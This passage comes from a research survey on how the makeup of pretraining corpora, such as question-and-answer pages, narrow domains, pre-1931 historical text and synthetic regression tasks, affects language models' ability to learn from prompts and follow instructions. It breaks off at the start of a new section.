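Adding question-and-answer pages does not always help. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, the predicted mixture had three times the original share of question-and-answer forums but no larger a share of FAQ pages. It also raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8%, close to the maximum allowed. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted mixture raised tutorials to 20.2% and cut question-and-answer forums to 0.5%. Academic prose can evidently help a model answer exam questions as part of a broad mixture. But the prompts contained five worked examples, so these results are weak evidence of how a model responds to a request without examples.

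A popular quality filter selects pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. This roughly triples the share of question-and-answer forums and doubles the share of FAQ pages. Models trained on the filtered pages averaged 55.1 on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6 without the filter. When the researchers copied only the filter's mix of topics and formats, the results were considerably worse, so most of the filter's benefit must come from which pages it picks within each category.

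Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH2*, looked for individual question-answer pairs to teach models to reason. They gathered 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and trained a simple classifier to recognise similar pages. They narrowed Common Crawl to 18 million pages using this classifier and judgements of whole websites by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another language model then extracted any question-answer pairs from each page, whatever their wording.

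Only 30% of the pages contained a natural question-answer pair, yielding about 5 million pairs in total. The search had already selected the most promising pages, so the rate across the whole web is presumably far lower. Yue and colleagues describe such material as plentiful but highly dispersed.

In a preliminary trial, training on the raw pages gave only limited gains, which the researchers attributed to the advertisements, menus and other clutter around the pairs. Two language models then tidied the pairs and filled in missing explanations, producing 10 million examples. Training on these raised the base model Mistral-7B's average score on seven reasoning tests from 38.8 to 52.8. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the human-written pairs and how much from the explanations the models added. In a sample of 50 tidied pairs, human annotators found that 78% were better than the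 originals and 10% contained new errors.

The source of the pairs mattered too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, pairs from educational sites raised the score from 47.4 to 58.0, while pairs from forums raised it only to 51.0. *MAmmoTH2* took its questions from the web, but *NaturalReasoning* (2025) describes a later approach in which a language model wrote 2.8 million questions to suit existing documents. Those questions add requests to the training data, so their number can't be used to estimate how many requests the data already contained.

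### Chatbot text in recent crawls

The web has also changed since people started publishing chatbot output. *FineWeb*, a 2024 Hugging Face report on a large public web corpus, tracked phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as a large language model" and "certainly!". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the crawl of spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. This is only a rough indicator, because people use some of these phrases too and plenty of chatbot text contains none of them.

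Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made a much more careful estimate. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026, ran two AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They used crawls from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, to help estimate how often the detectors flagged human writing. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was highest (27.5%) on the sites that other sites link to least, such as small-business sites, and lowest (11.6%) on the most central ones.

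Most AI-written text may not look like a conversation. For example, a roofing company might use a chatbot to write its home page. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives more specific evidence about transcripts by comparing the Pile, which dates from before conversations with AI assistants were widely available, with Dolma v1.7, a later corpus that contains them.

Chatbot conversations in recent crawls complicate any test of what ordinary documents teach. A base model trained on such a crawl may answer questions well because of those conversations, even if forums and FAQ pages contributed little. Cheng and colleagues took their medical and legal corpora from the Pile, so their results largely avoid this problem.

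### Measuring the diversity of a corpus

All these counts require choosing in advance which patterns to look for. Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, propose the diversity coefficient, which avoids that choice. It measures the variety of a corpus as the average distance between randomly chosen batches of text, where the distance depends on which of a language model's weights matter most for predicting each batch.

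To compute it, they draw a batch B of passages and fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2 on it. They then calculate the gradient g, which shows how a small change to each weight w would alter the log-probability of a token x̂ₜ that the model predicts:

g = ∇_w log p_w(x̂ₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Averaging the square of each entry of g over the batch gives a vector f_B with one number per weight. A large number means that the predictions are sensitive to that weight. The diversity coefficient of a dataset D is the expected cosine distance between the vectors of two random batches:

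div(D) = E[ 1 − (f_B₁ · f_B₂) / (‖f_B₁‖ ‖f_B₂‖) ]

If the same weights matter to the same relative degree in both batches, the distance is zero.

| Text | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---|
| One token repeated almost throughout | 0.053 |
| US patents | 0.158 |
| PubMed abstracts | 0.168 |
| Hacker News, a discussion site | 0.201 |
| WikiText-103, from Wikipedia | 0.214 |
| C4, a cleaned web crawl | 0.237 |
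| The Pile | 0.246 |
| Random tokens | 0.404 |

Medical abstracts have a much lower coefficient than general web text, which supports the claim that they are narrow in some sense. Miranda and colleagues also trained models from scratch on patents, on abstracts, or on an equal mixture of the two (coefficient 0.195), keeping the number of tokens fixed within each comparison. Models trained on text with a higher coefficient had lower loss on general web text.

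Testing the broad claim about variety requires this kind of control. However, the experiment measured only loss, not whether the models could respond to prompts. It also compared only three training sets, and mixing patents with abstracts changes the subject, vocabulary and layout at once.

There is little evidence that the coefficient captures format, although it could in principle, since a change of layout may change which weights matter. Miranda and colleagues checked it on artificial text by varying the number of hidden topics and the vocabulary size, but did not vary layout separately. Hacker News, where users constantly reply to one another, scores lower than encyclopedia articles. Random tokens score highest of all, even though they contain no tasks a model could learn.

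The coefficient also depends on how the batches are drawn. Five parts of the Pile scored 0.217 when each batch mixed the sources, but 0.294 when each batch came from one source and was compared with batches from other sources. A corpus could therefore contain many formats and still get a modest score if every batch contained a similar mix. A direct test of the coefficient's sensitivity to format would be to compute it for one set of medical facts, written first as abstracts and then as a mixture of abstracts, FAQ pages and forum threads.

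### Removing parallel structures

A count or a diversity score cannot show that a pattern teaches a model anything. Chen and colleagues altered the training text to test whether parallel structures, their term for pairs of similarly built phrases, do so.

One of their examples is a passage about infant mortality that contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the first phrase to predict that a year will follow "in" the second time, even though neither phrase is a request. In a few-shot prompt, the model likewise has to find what the worked examples have in common and continue in the same way.

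To find such pairs automatically, they relied on the idea that practice on one example of a task should help with another. They took GPT-2, trained it for a single step to predict the last token of the earlier phrase, and checked whether the last token of the later phrase had become more likely:

α = log p(x₂ | c₂; w′) − log p(x₂ | c₂; w)

Here x₂ is the last token of the later phrase, c₂ is the text just before it, and w and w′ are the model's weights before and after the training step. If the probability of "2013" rose from 0.02 to 0.03, α would be about 0.41. A high α indicates a strong parallel structure. Testing every pair separately would take too long, so the team trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. These scores correlated at 0.71 with those from testing pairs separately.

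They then damaged the strongest structures by replacing the last token of each later phrase with a random one, and continued training four GPT-2 models, ranging from 117 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. Any noise in the training text might make a model worse, so as a control they replaced the same number of tokens at random positions instead.

The test consisted of nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a string, with 64 to 128 worked examples in each prompt. The 345-million-parameter model scored 34.8 percentage points above chance after training on clean text, 34.9 after training on randomly damaged text and 16.7 after training on text with damaged parallel structures. Damaging parallel structures lowered scores by an average of 51% across the four model sizes, but bigger models lost proportionally less. Judging by the average scores,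 the smallest model lost about 71% of its accuracy above chance and the largest about 38%.

Exact repetition explains only part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues left repeated phrases intact and damaged only the other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. The ability to copy a string fell by 81.8%, although the text still contained all its repetitions. Dependence on text far back does not seem to be enough either. Damaging tokens that had such dependence but were outside parallel structures lowered accuracy by 17.5%.

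They also fine-tuned the damaged models on 128 examples of each task. Accuracy was almost the same whether the damage was to parallel structures or random tokens, at 62.4% and 62.1% for the largest model. The models could still learn the tasks but had become worse at picking them up from a prompt. The domain-training results showed a similar split, where scores fell with prompting and rose with fine-tuning, but here the researchers know what they changed in the text.

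The experiment is less direct evidence about narrow corpora. Chen and colleagues put random tokens where the pattern should have continued, rather than deleting the structures or training models from scratch without them. This trains a model to stop relying on such patterns, and they chose the method partly because it would make the model unlearn what it already knew. Medical abstracts may lack some useful patterns, but they don't contain scrambled ones, and missing patterns might do much less harm than scrambled ones.

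The paper also concludes that the diversity of parallel structures is crucial. The structures it found ranged from punctuation and sentence grammar to a basketball player's name followed by a position. But the main experiment damaged the strongest pairs of every kind together, so it did not separate the effect of the structures' variety from the effect of their number. The results without repeated phrases do show that one common kind is not enough by itself.

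Useful structures need not look like instructions, so counting question marks is a poor way to judge what a model can learn from a corpus. If PubMed contains many passages like the one about infant mortality, a model trained further on abstracts should remain fairly good at using worked examples, and any loss should appear mainly on prompts that contain only a request. The average scores that Cheng and colleagues report cannot confirm this, because they combine tasks with and without worked examples.

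## Models trained from scratch on different corpora

Chen and colleagues changed the text used to continue training an existing model. Training a model from scratch on one corpus tests the effect of narrow text more directly, because whatever the model can do with a prompt must come from that corpus. Few groups have done this with real text, because each corpus needs a full training run.

### Seven Korean corpora

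Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, split the training text of HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3 from the web company NAVER, by source. They trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on each of seven corpora: blogs, a community site, news, comment threads, a question-and-answer site, encyclopedias, and Modu, a small public collection of news, other writing, speech, web pages and chat messages. Each model trained for 72,000 steps, or about 150 billion tokens, so models with small corpora saw the same text many times.

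The team tested the models on four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news headlines by topic, translating between Korean and English, and answering questions about a passage. For the last task they used KorQuAD, whose passages come from Korean Wikipedia. The prompt contained a passage, four questions with their answers, and a fifth question for the model. The F1 score here measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

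| Training text | Corpus size (billions of tokens) | KorQuAD, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full HyperCLOVA mixture | 150 | 73.47 |
| Blogs | 150 | 69.34 |
| Blogs, smaller sample | 54 | 68.10 |
| Blogs, smallest sample | 27 | 23.41 |
| Community site | 82.5 | 14.26 |
| News | 73.1 | 9.96 |
| Community site and news | 150 | 22.72 |
| Comment threads | 40.7 | 33.33 |
| Question-and-answer site | 27.0 | 18.99 |
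| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 11.88 |
| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedias | 28.7 | 61.00 |
| Modu (five-part mixture) | 5.9 | 49.29 |

The model trained on the question-and-answer site did badly even though its corpus consists of questions followed by answers, which counts against the simplest version of the pattern explanation. In the paper's sample document, one person asks what a dialect word means and another explains it in a sentence. Text like this trains a model to answer from what it has learned, whereas KorQuAD requires it to find the answer in a passage. The encyclopedias supplied passages without questions, and the model trained on them also did badly. A model trained on both corpora scored 61.00. Shin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the reading task from next-word prediction on the two kinds of text.

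The question-and-answer model did learn one task well, translating from Korean into English. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored higher than any other single-source model and slightly higher than the model trained on the full mixture (6.81 BLEU against 6.15). About 2.5% of its corpus consists of Koreans asking about English, often with a sentence in both languages. As in the experiments that removed translations from training text, a small amount of relevant material was enough to teach the task. A question-and-answer corpus seems to teach the particular tasks its questions involve rather than a general readiness to respond to prompts.

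Adding the encyclopedias to the question-and-answer site also gives the best evidence here that variety can matter more than amount. It increased the number of tokens by only 6% but more than tripled the score. A blog corpus of nearly the same size, which the model went through about as often, produced a score of 23.41. Some of the gain may come from shared subject matter, since the encyclopedias include the Wikipedia articles from which KorQuAD takes its passages. But the combined model was also better at sorting headlines, scoring 42.84, compared with 9.23 for the question-and-answer site and 27.99 for the encyclopedias. It hardly improved at judging film reviews, where it reached 59.17% and guessing gives about 50%.

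The number of sources is a poor measure of a corpus's diversity, because more sources did not always help. The model trained on a mixture of community posts and news scored 22.72, no better than the model trained on the blog corpus, although the mixture had as many tokens and drew on two sources instead of one.

Training on blogs alone was sufficient. Korean blogs apparently cover many kinds of text. Shin and colleagues did not measure this variety directly, but they tested how well each model predicted text from the other sources. On community posts, news, questions and answers, and encyclopedias, the blog model was second only to the model trained on that source.

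The amount of text still mattered. Halving the blog corpus from 54 to 27 billion tokens cut the KorQuAD score from 68.10 to 23.41, but lowered scores by only about 3 points on film reviews and 10 on headlines. The KorQuAD figure may be partly due to chance, because the team trained one model per corpus and could not repeat the test with other worked examples, as each passage has only five questions. Shrinking the full mixture lowered the KorQuAD score much less. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 56.17% with 150 billion tokens to 55.13% with 56 billion and 36.72% with 6 billion, which is still over three times the 10.91% from 27 billion tokens of blogs.

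### Worked examples that lowered scores

The models that failed with prompts had learned a lot about Korean. This is easy to see on the news headline task, because Shin and colleagues report results without worked examples, with 70 examples, and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Training text | No examples | 70 examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 42.79 | 59.57 | 86.47 |
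| Blogs | 49.34 | 60.68 | 86.21 |
| Community site | 38.12 | 11.04 | 85.45 |
| News | 48.03 | 14.36 | 86.57 |
| Question-and-answer site | 36.06 | 9.23 | 84.46 |
| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedias | 37.71 | 42.84 | 84.00 |

For three of these models, adding 70 headlines with their correct topics to the prompt made the result far worse. The question-and-answer model's score fell almost to 8.26, the score for always naming the most common topic. After fine-tuning, all 13 models compared scored between 82.37 and 87.52. Cheng's medical models and Chen's damaged ones had shown a similar gap between prompting and fine-tuning results, but these models had no earlier, broader training to forget.

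The news model shows how little a matching subject can help. It was trained on 73 billion tokens of news and could link a headline to its topic, but it could not use a list of labelled headlines. Adding news to the mixture of questions, answers and encyclopedias even lowered the few-shot score on headlines from 42.84 to 27.54.

The scores without examples, though, measure association more than the ability to follow a request. The team compared the probabilities that a model gave to seven topic names and took the highest, so the model never had to write an answer in a suitable form. On KorQuAD the model does have to write its answer, but the paper lists the same scores with and without examples for almost every model, which makes them useless for this comparison.

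Loss predicted these differences poorly. Shin and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on text from all seven sources. The community-site model had the second-lowest perplexity of the single-source models (170.85, where lower is better) but could do very little with worked examples. The Modu model had a perplexity of 226.01 but did better on every task except translation. Within a single training run, though, perplexity and few-shot scores improved together. The mismatch between models weakens the diversity-coefficient experiment by Miranda and colleagues as evidence about prompting, since that experiment measured only loss.

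Repetition is another difference between the Korean models. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a simple formula for it:

r = h × D_total / D_target

Here D_total is the number of tokens in the training run, h is the share from a scarce source, D_target is the size of that source in tokens, and r is the number of passes over it. When a model trains on one source alone, h is 1, so the news model made about two passes over its corpus, the question-and-answer model 5.6 and the Modu model 25. The encyclopedia model began to overfit, so the team used its weights from step 12,000, after about 15 passes. Repetition helps up to a point and then does harm, but it cannot explain the ranking, because the Modu model did far better after 25 passes than the news model did after two.

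It may, however, make the results a poor guide to larger runs. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that small experiments on data mixtures mislead when they repeat a scarce source more or less often than the full run will. Most of the Korean models are also small. Shin and colleagues trained a few with 6.9 billion parameters, but only to compare different amounts of the full mixture, so a larger model might do better when trained on news or community posts alone.

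### Removing one source from a broad mixture

The best-known experiment in English works in the opposite direction, by removing sources from a broad corpus. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, including nine on the Pile with one group of sources missing. They fine-tuned these models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and tested them on 27 question-answering datasets.

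| Source removed | Share of the corpus | Change in average result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 7% | −1.4% |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2% |
| Legal text | 9% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% |
| Social text | 1% | +0.4% |

Longpre and colleagues conclude that varied sources matter more than the quality or size of the data. The table supports part of this. Removing books did far more harm than removing code and mathematics, which make up almost three times as much of the corpus. Results on academic questions fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl and rose by 2.2% without academic papers, presumably because the web includes much of the same material. But the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from those of size and quality, because Common Crawl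 is the largest source as well as a very varied one, and books rank near the top on the study's measure of quality.

Another result from the same study fits the conclusion less well. Removing the 9% of C4 web pages with the lowest quality scores raised the average by 2.5%. Removing 54% of the pages still left it 0.7% above the unfiltered baseline, even though this reduces both the amount of text and its variety. The variety that low-quality pages add therefore seems to help little.

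The main weakness of these results as evidence about prompting is that every model was fine-tuned before the test. Longpre and colleagues suspect that their findings carry over to prompts, but the Korean experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since fine-tuning nearly erased differences that were enormous when the models had only a prompt. Removing books or web pages might harm prompting much more than it harms the fine-tuned models in this table, or the removals might rank differently by how much harm they do.

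Newer mixture studies control their data more carefully, but few test prompting in a useful way. *Olmix* (2026) uses models with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of web text, sorted into the 24 topics that Wettig and colleagues defined. It measures how well the models predict the correct answer on 52 tasks, in bits per byte. However, a model can assign the correct answer a fairly high probability and still generate a different one when prompted. *DataFlex* (2026) reports five-shot results for models trained from scratch on different weightings of SlimPajama's sources. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the best score with 6 billion tokens was 26.04%, so the comparison shows almost nothing about prompting.

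*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) bears more directly on whether synthetic tasks can replace suitable text. The researchers kept 70% of the training mixture fixed and varied the rest, then measured how often a model solved Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark at least once in 20 attempts. The best result came when 75% of the variable part was text resembling the target and 25% was curated synthetic tasks. When synthetic tasks made up the whole variable part, the model did worse than with none. An automatic method that chose proportions by training loss cut the target-like text to below 5% within 5,000 steps, and it also did worse than fixed mixtures of the same sources. Both findings concern code, but they agree with the Korean results that a corpus of tasks can fail alone and still improve a mixture, and that loss is a poor basis for choosing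 training data.

### Models trained only on old text

Text from before the web covers a huge range of subjects but contains no web forums, FAQ pages or chatbot conversations. Most researchers who train "vintage" models on this text want to study the past or test forecasting without hindsight. Their models also give some idea of what a model can do with a prompt when its training text has no examples of people writing to computers.

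In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and compute on web text from FineWeb. The twin did better on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well at basic language understanding and arithmetic.

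Talkie can also learn a little from worked examples of something new. Levine and colleagues gave a series of vintage models and their web-trained twins problems from HumanEval, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples. The vintage models solved far fewer problems, and their correct programs were either one line long or small edits of an example. Given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with scale. A model can evidently acquire some in-context learning without training on the web, although the twins had the advantage here of having already seen code.

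To make talkie answer requests, the team extracted pairs of instructions and responses from texts of its own period: etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. After tuning on these, they used preference training, which shifts a model towards the better of its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers to prompts such as requests to summarise a document. Talkie's average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts held out from training. A last round of tuning used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

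The model was rated 2.0 after tuning on the pairs from old manuals, so those pairs alone had not taught it to follow instructions well. Levine and colleagues give no ratings for the base model or the twin, so it is hard to conclude more. The later rating may also be too high, because the same judge supplied the training signal.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide an outside test in *Chronologic*, with 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. The questions cover facts, missing sentences, and requests such as writing a passage that an Indian historian might have published in 1922. The team scored models either by checking which of several given answers the model assigned the highest probability, or by having another language model compare the model's written answer with real passages from the period.

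| Model | Knowledge, most probable answer | Knowledge, written answer | Writing a passage or dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 44.0 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| talkie, tuned | 25.1 | 22.6 | 32.9 |
| Web twin, base | 34.1 | not tested | not tested |

Scores in the two knowledge columns can't be compared directly, because a model can pick the right answer from a list by luck. Still, the base model seems to know a fair amount about the period that it leaves out of its own answers. Tuning nearly tripled its score for writing passages, but hardly changed its score for written answers about facts and made it worse at recognising correct facts. Even the tuned model scored only 6.3 when it had to write missing sentences, and Underwood and colleagues think it struggled with the complexity of the task. GPT-6-Astra scored 93.0 on the same questions, but it differs from talkie in so many ways that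 the gap is little evidence of how training on old text affects performance.

### A model built from one library

TypewriterLM comes closer to being trained on a single source. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, of which 97.7% come from one collection of digitised books at Harvard Library. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained for about 2.6 passes over the corpus. Only about 0.4% of the tokens come from parliamentary debates, court proceedings and a small collection of dialogues, where people question one another. The books cover literature, science, law, philosophy and many other subjects, so the corpus is narrow in source, and probably in format, but not in subject.

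The tuning method is unusually strict. Each response comes from a historical passage p and may use only words from

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejects any response that breaks this rule, with some allowance for inflected forms and scanning errors. The team made a small set of 1,030 examples, following LIMA, an earlier project that tuned a modern model on a few carefully chosen ones. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for most of these, and people checked them. Thirty examples are conversations drawn from catechisms, literary dialogues and debates in Parliament. For a larger set of 287,860 examples, the team trained TypewriterLM itself to write a suitable instruction for a given historical response, and used another language model to remove poor matches.

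Two tests rank the resulting versions in opposite orders. In AlpacaEval, a judge, here GPT-4o-mini, picks the better of two models' answers to an open request. Luo and colleagues kept 376 prompts that someone could plausibly have answered in 1913, and compared both versions with GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on text from before 1900. The version with 1,030 examples won 46.5% of the time and the version with 287,860 won 42.0%. On 263 suitable prompts from IFEval, which checks whether models follow explicit instructions, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900. However, the version with the small set was significantly worse than the tuned talkie on all four measures, while the version with the large set was significantly worse on only one.

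A difference of 4.5 percentage points on 376 prompts could easily arise by chance, so the AlpacaEval ranking means little. The tests also differ in what they reward. An AlpacaEval judge may favor a fluent answer that ignores a length limit, but the same answer would fail IFEval. More examples may help a model obey such limits without making its answers more pleasing. The large set also differs from the small one in how its instructions were produced, so even the IFEval result does not isolate the effect of size.

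Luo and colleagues also asked historical models about events from before each model's cutoff. Each question described an event and asked for an explanation and the year. The strict scoring rule required the correct year and at least one correct detail that was not in the question. The looser rule required only the detail.

| Model and tuning | Strict, before | Strict, after | Looser, before | Looser, after |
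|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 2.9% | 34.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 0.9% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 0.9% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 20.3% |

Under the strict rule, talkie answered about 21 of 719 questions correctly before tuning and 248 after. Testing only the base model would have suggested that it knew almost no history. The 1,030 tuning examples can hardly have taught TypewriterLM the details of many world events, so some of what it recalled after tuning must already have been in its weights. This is less certain for talkie, because its tuning data included encyclopedia material and long exchanges with a modern model, either of which could have added facts.

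The tuned models' scores still differ widely, but variety is not the only difference between their corpora. Talkie has nearly twice as many parameters as TypewriterLM and was trained on almost five times as much distinct text, including newspapers, which report events as they happen. GPT-1900 has less than half of TypewriterLM's parameters, and its tuning data includes answers from a modern model. It scored 5.6% under the strict rule, close to TypewriterLM's best score. Two smaller models of nineteenth-century English together answered at most one question correctly.

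### Scanning errors, period language and modern help

Errors in scanned text could account for much of the gap between talkie and its twin. Old print reaches a model through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of pages into text. OCR can introduce many errors that the twin's web pages do not have. In the team's sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Scarecrow and Dorothy approach "the Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues trained models on OCR text and on human-typed versions of the same works. For the same amount of computing, OCR text gave 30% of the performance of the typed text, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

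To remove scanning debris from the Harvard books, Luo and colleagues deleted every remaining paragraph shorter than 100 characters. This rule would also delete many short questions and replies printed as separate paragraphs, as in a catechism or a play. If a shortage of input-output patterns makes prompting less effective, the filter may have made that shortage worse.

The age of the language also affects scores. Luo and colleagues first removed questions that required knowledge from after 1800 from HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes, which barely changed the scores. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in older prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, while TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to about one. The IFEval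 and AlpacaEval prompts were filtered by subject but kept their modern wording, so some of what looks like poor instruction following may be difficulty with modern English.

Fine-tuning may not remove such a mismatch. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found that a gap in time between the pre-training text and the test still lowered results after fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test. The effect was small, about 0.4 points per year on average, and extrapolating it across a century would be unjustified. Still, the finding suggests that talkie's manuals and encyclopedias, which are as old as its corpus, would do little to prepare it for modern requests.

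Modern models shaped the tuned versions to different degrees. Talkie was trained on Claude's preferences and conversations, and an earlier version with 7 billion parameters began answering in listicles after preference training. Its ability to follow instructions therefore can't be attributed to old text alone. TypewriterLM is better evidence, because all the responses it was tuned on come from historical documents, although Claude wrote most of the instructions in the small set and language models helped select the examples. Some text from after the cutoff dates also got into both corpora. TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia, probably from a series of reports that began in 1882 and continued long after 1913. Under the looser rule, though, no historical model recalled more than 0.9% of events from after its cutoff, which is too little to explain its other results.

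Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, at the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historical models, and Underwood's team tested the same model. Luo and colleagues have moved to a second version of TypewriterLM, which they used in their published recall tests. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the approach to Classical Chinese.

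The talkie team already has most of what it needs to test whether the web's questions and answers make a model easier to instruct. Training a larger model would not settle this. The team's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, offers the web twin for controlled comparisons, but only as a base model. The team could tune the twin on the same pairs from old manuals, without any help from Claude, and give both models requests in the language of 1930 and of today. With identical tuning, the results would show how much the pre-training text matters. If the twin followed instructions better in both kinds of language, its web text would be the likely reason, although cleaner text could also explain the result until the team retranscribed the old books.

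## Experiments with artificial tasks, where diversity can be set exactly

No one can list all the tasks in a real corpus, and corpora that differ in diversity usually also differ in size, subject and quality. Researchers therefore train small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on invented data. They choose how many tasks the data contain, how many examples each has and how much the tasks differ, so they can raise diversity while holding the amount of training fixed.

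### Two ways to predict the next answer

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w, which turns an input x, also a list of eight numbers, into an output y:

y = w · x + noise

The dot means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in x and adding the results. The model reads up to 16 pairs of x and y that share the same w, and predicts each y from the pairs before it, as in a few-shot prompt. During training, w comes from a fixed set of M tasks, so M measures task diversity. The researchers then test the model on new values of w.

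An ideal predictor for the training data would know all M tasks and work out which one it was facing. It gives each known task wᵢ a weight pᵢ according to how well that task explains the pairs so far, and takes the average:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( − Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights add up to one. No other predictor has a lower expected training loss.

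Ridge regression ignores the training tasks and suits any w drawn from a normal distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X has one row for each input seen so far, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The formula fits the pairs directly but shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

A one-dimensional case shows how much the two estimates can differ. Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new task is w = 0.5. Every example in the prompt has x = 1 and y = 0.5. On the first example, the prediction from w = 1 is off by 0.5 and the prediction from w = −1 is off by 1.5. The weights of the two tasks are therefore proportional to e^−0.5 and e^−4.5, which gives 98% and 2%. The weighted average of w is 0.96. Ridge regression, assuming that w has a variance of 1, gives 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

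| Examples in the prompt | Finite-set estimate | Ridge estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

More examples in the prompt only make the finite-set predictor more certain of a wrong answer. It has already learned the tasks w = 1 and w = −1 perfectly, so more training on them would not help either. It needs training on other tasks. Eleven tasks spaced evenly from −1 to 1 would put every value in that range within 0.1 of a known task, but an equally fine grid in eight dimensions would require 11⁸ tasks, or more than 200 million.

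### The threshold in the number of tasks

The transformers needed far fewer tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, they behaved like the finite-set predictor, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As M grew, their behaviour became more like ridge regression. With 1,024 tasks they beat the finite-set predictor on new tasks, and with 32,768 they did as well as ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training the model on more sequences without adding tasks. Below about 16,000 tasks, the extra data generally made the model more like the finite-set predictor, and so worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra data made it more like ridge regression, even though the finite-set predictor would have had a lower training loss.

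This strongly supports the claim that the variety of tasks matters more than the amount of data, at least below the threshold. Above it, the model has enough tasks and improves with more data from the same ones.

The threshold depends on the model as well as the data. It was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and making that transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the model less accurate. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, so it grew slowly compared with the space of possible tasks.

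Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, worked out a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer. Let k be the number of training tasks and d the number of dimensions. With very long prompts and plenty of training data, the difference in error between new tasks and training tasks is

gap = c × (1 − k/d) if k < d, and 0 if k > d

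where c depends on the noise and on the ratio of training data to prompt length. A pure memoriser, by contrast, would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with d. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the transition remains when the training tasks favour some directions over others, and that it does not depend on which tasks the test uses.

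For eight dimensions, this theory predicts the change at eight tasks, whereas Raventós's threshold is above 16,000. The two studies define the transition differently, and the simplified transformer cannot fully reproduce the finite-set predictor, so neither figure shows how many tasks a text corpus needs.

### Whether the general ability lasts

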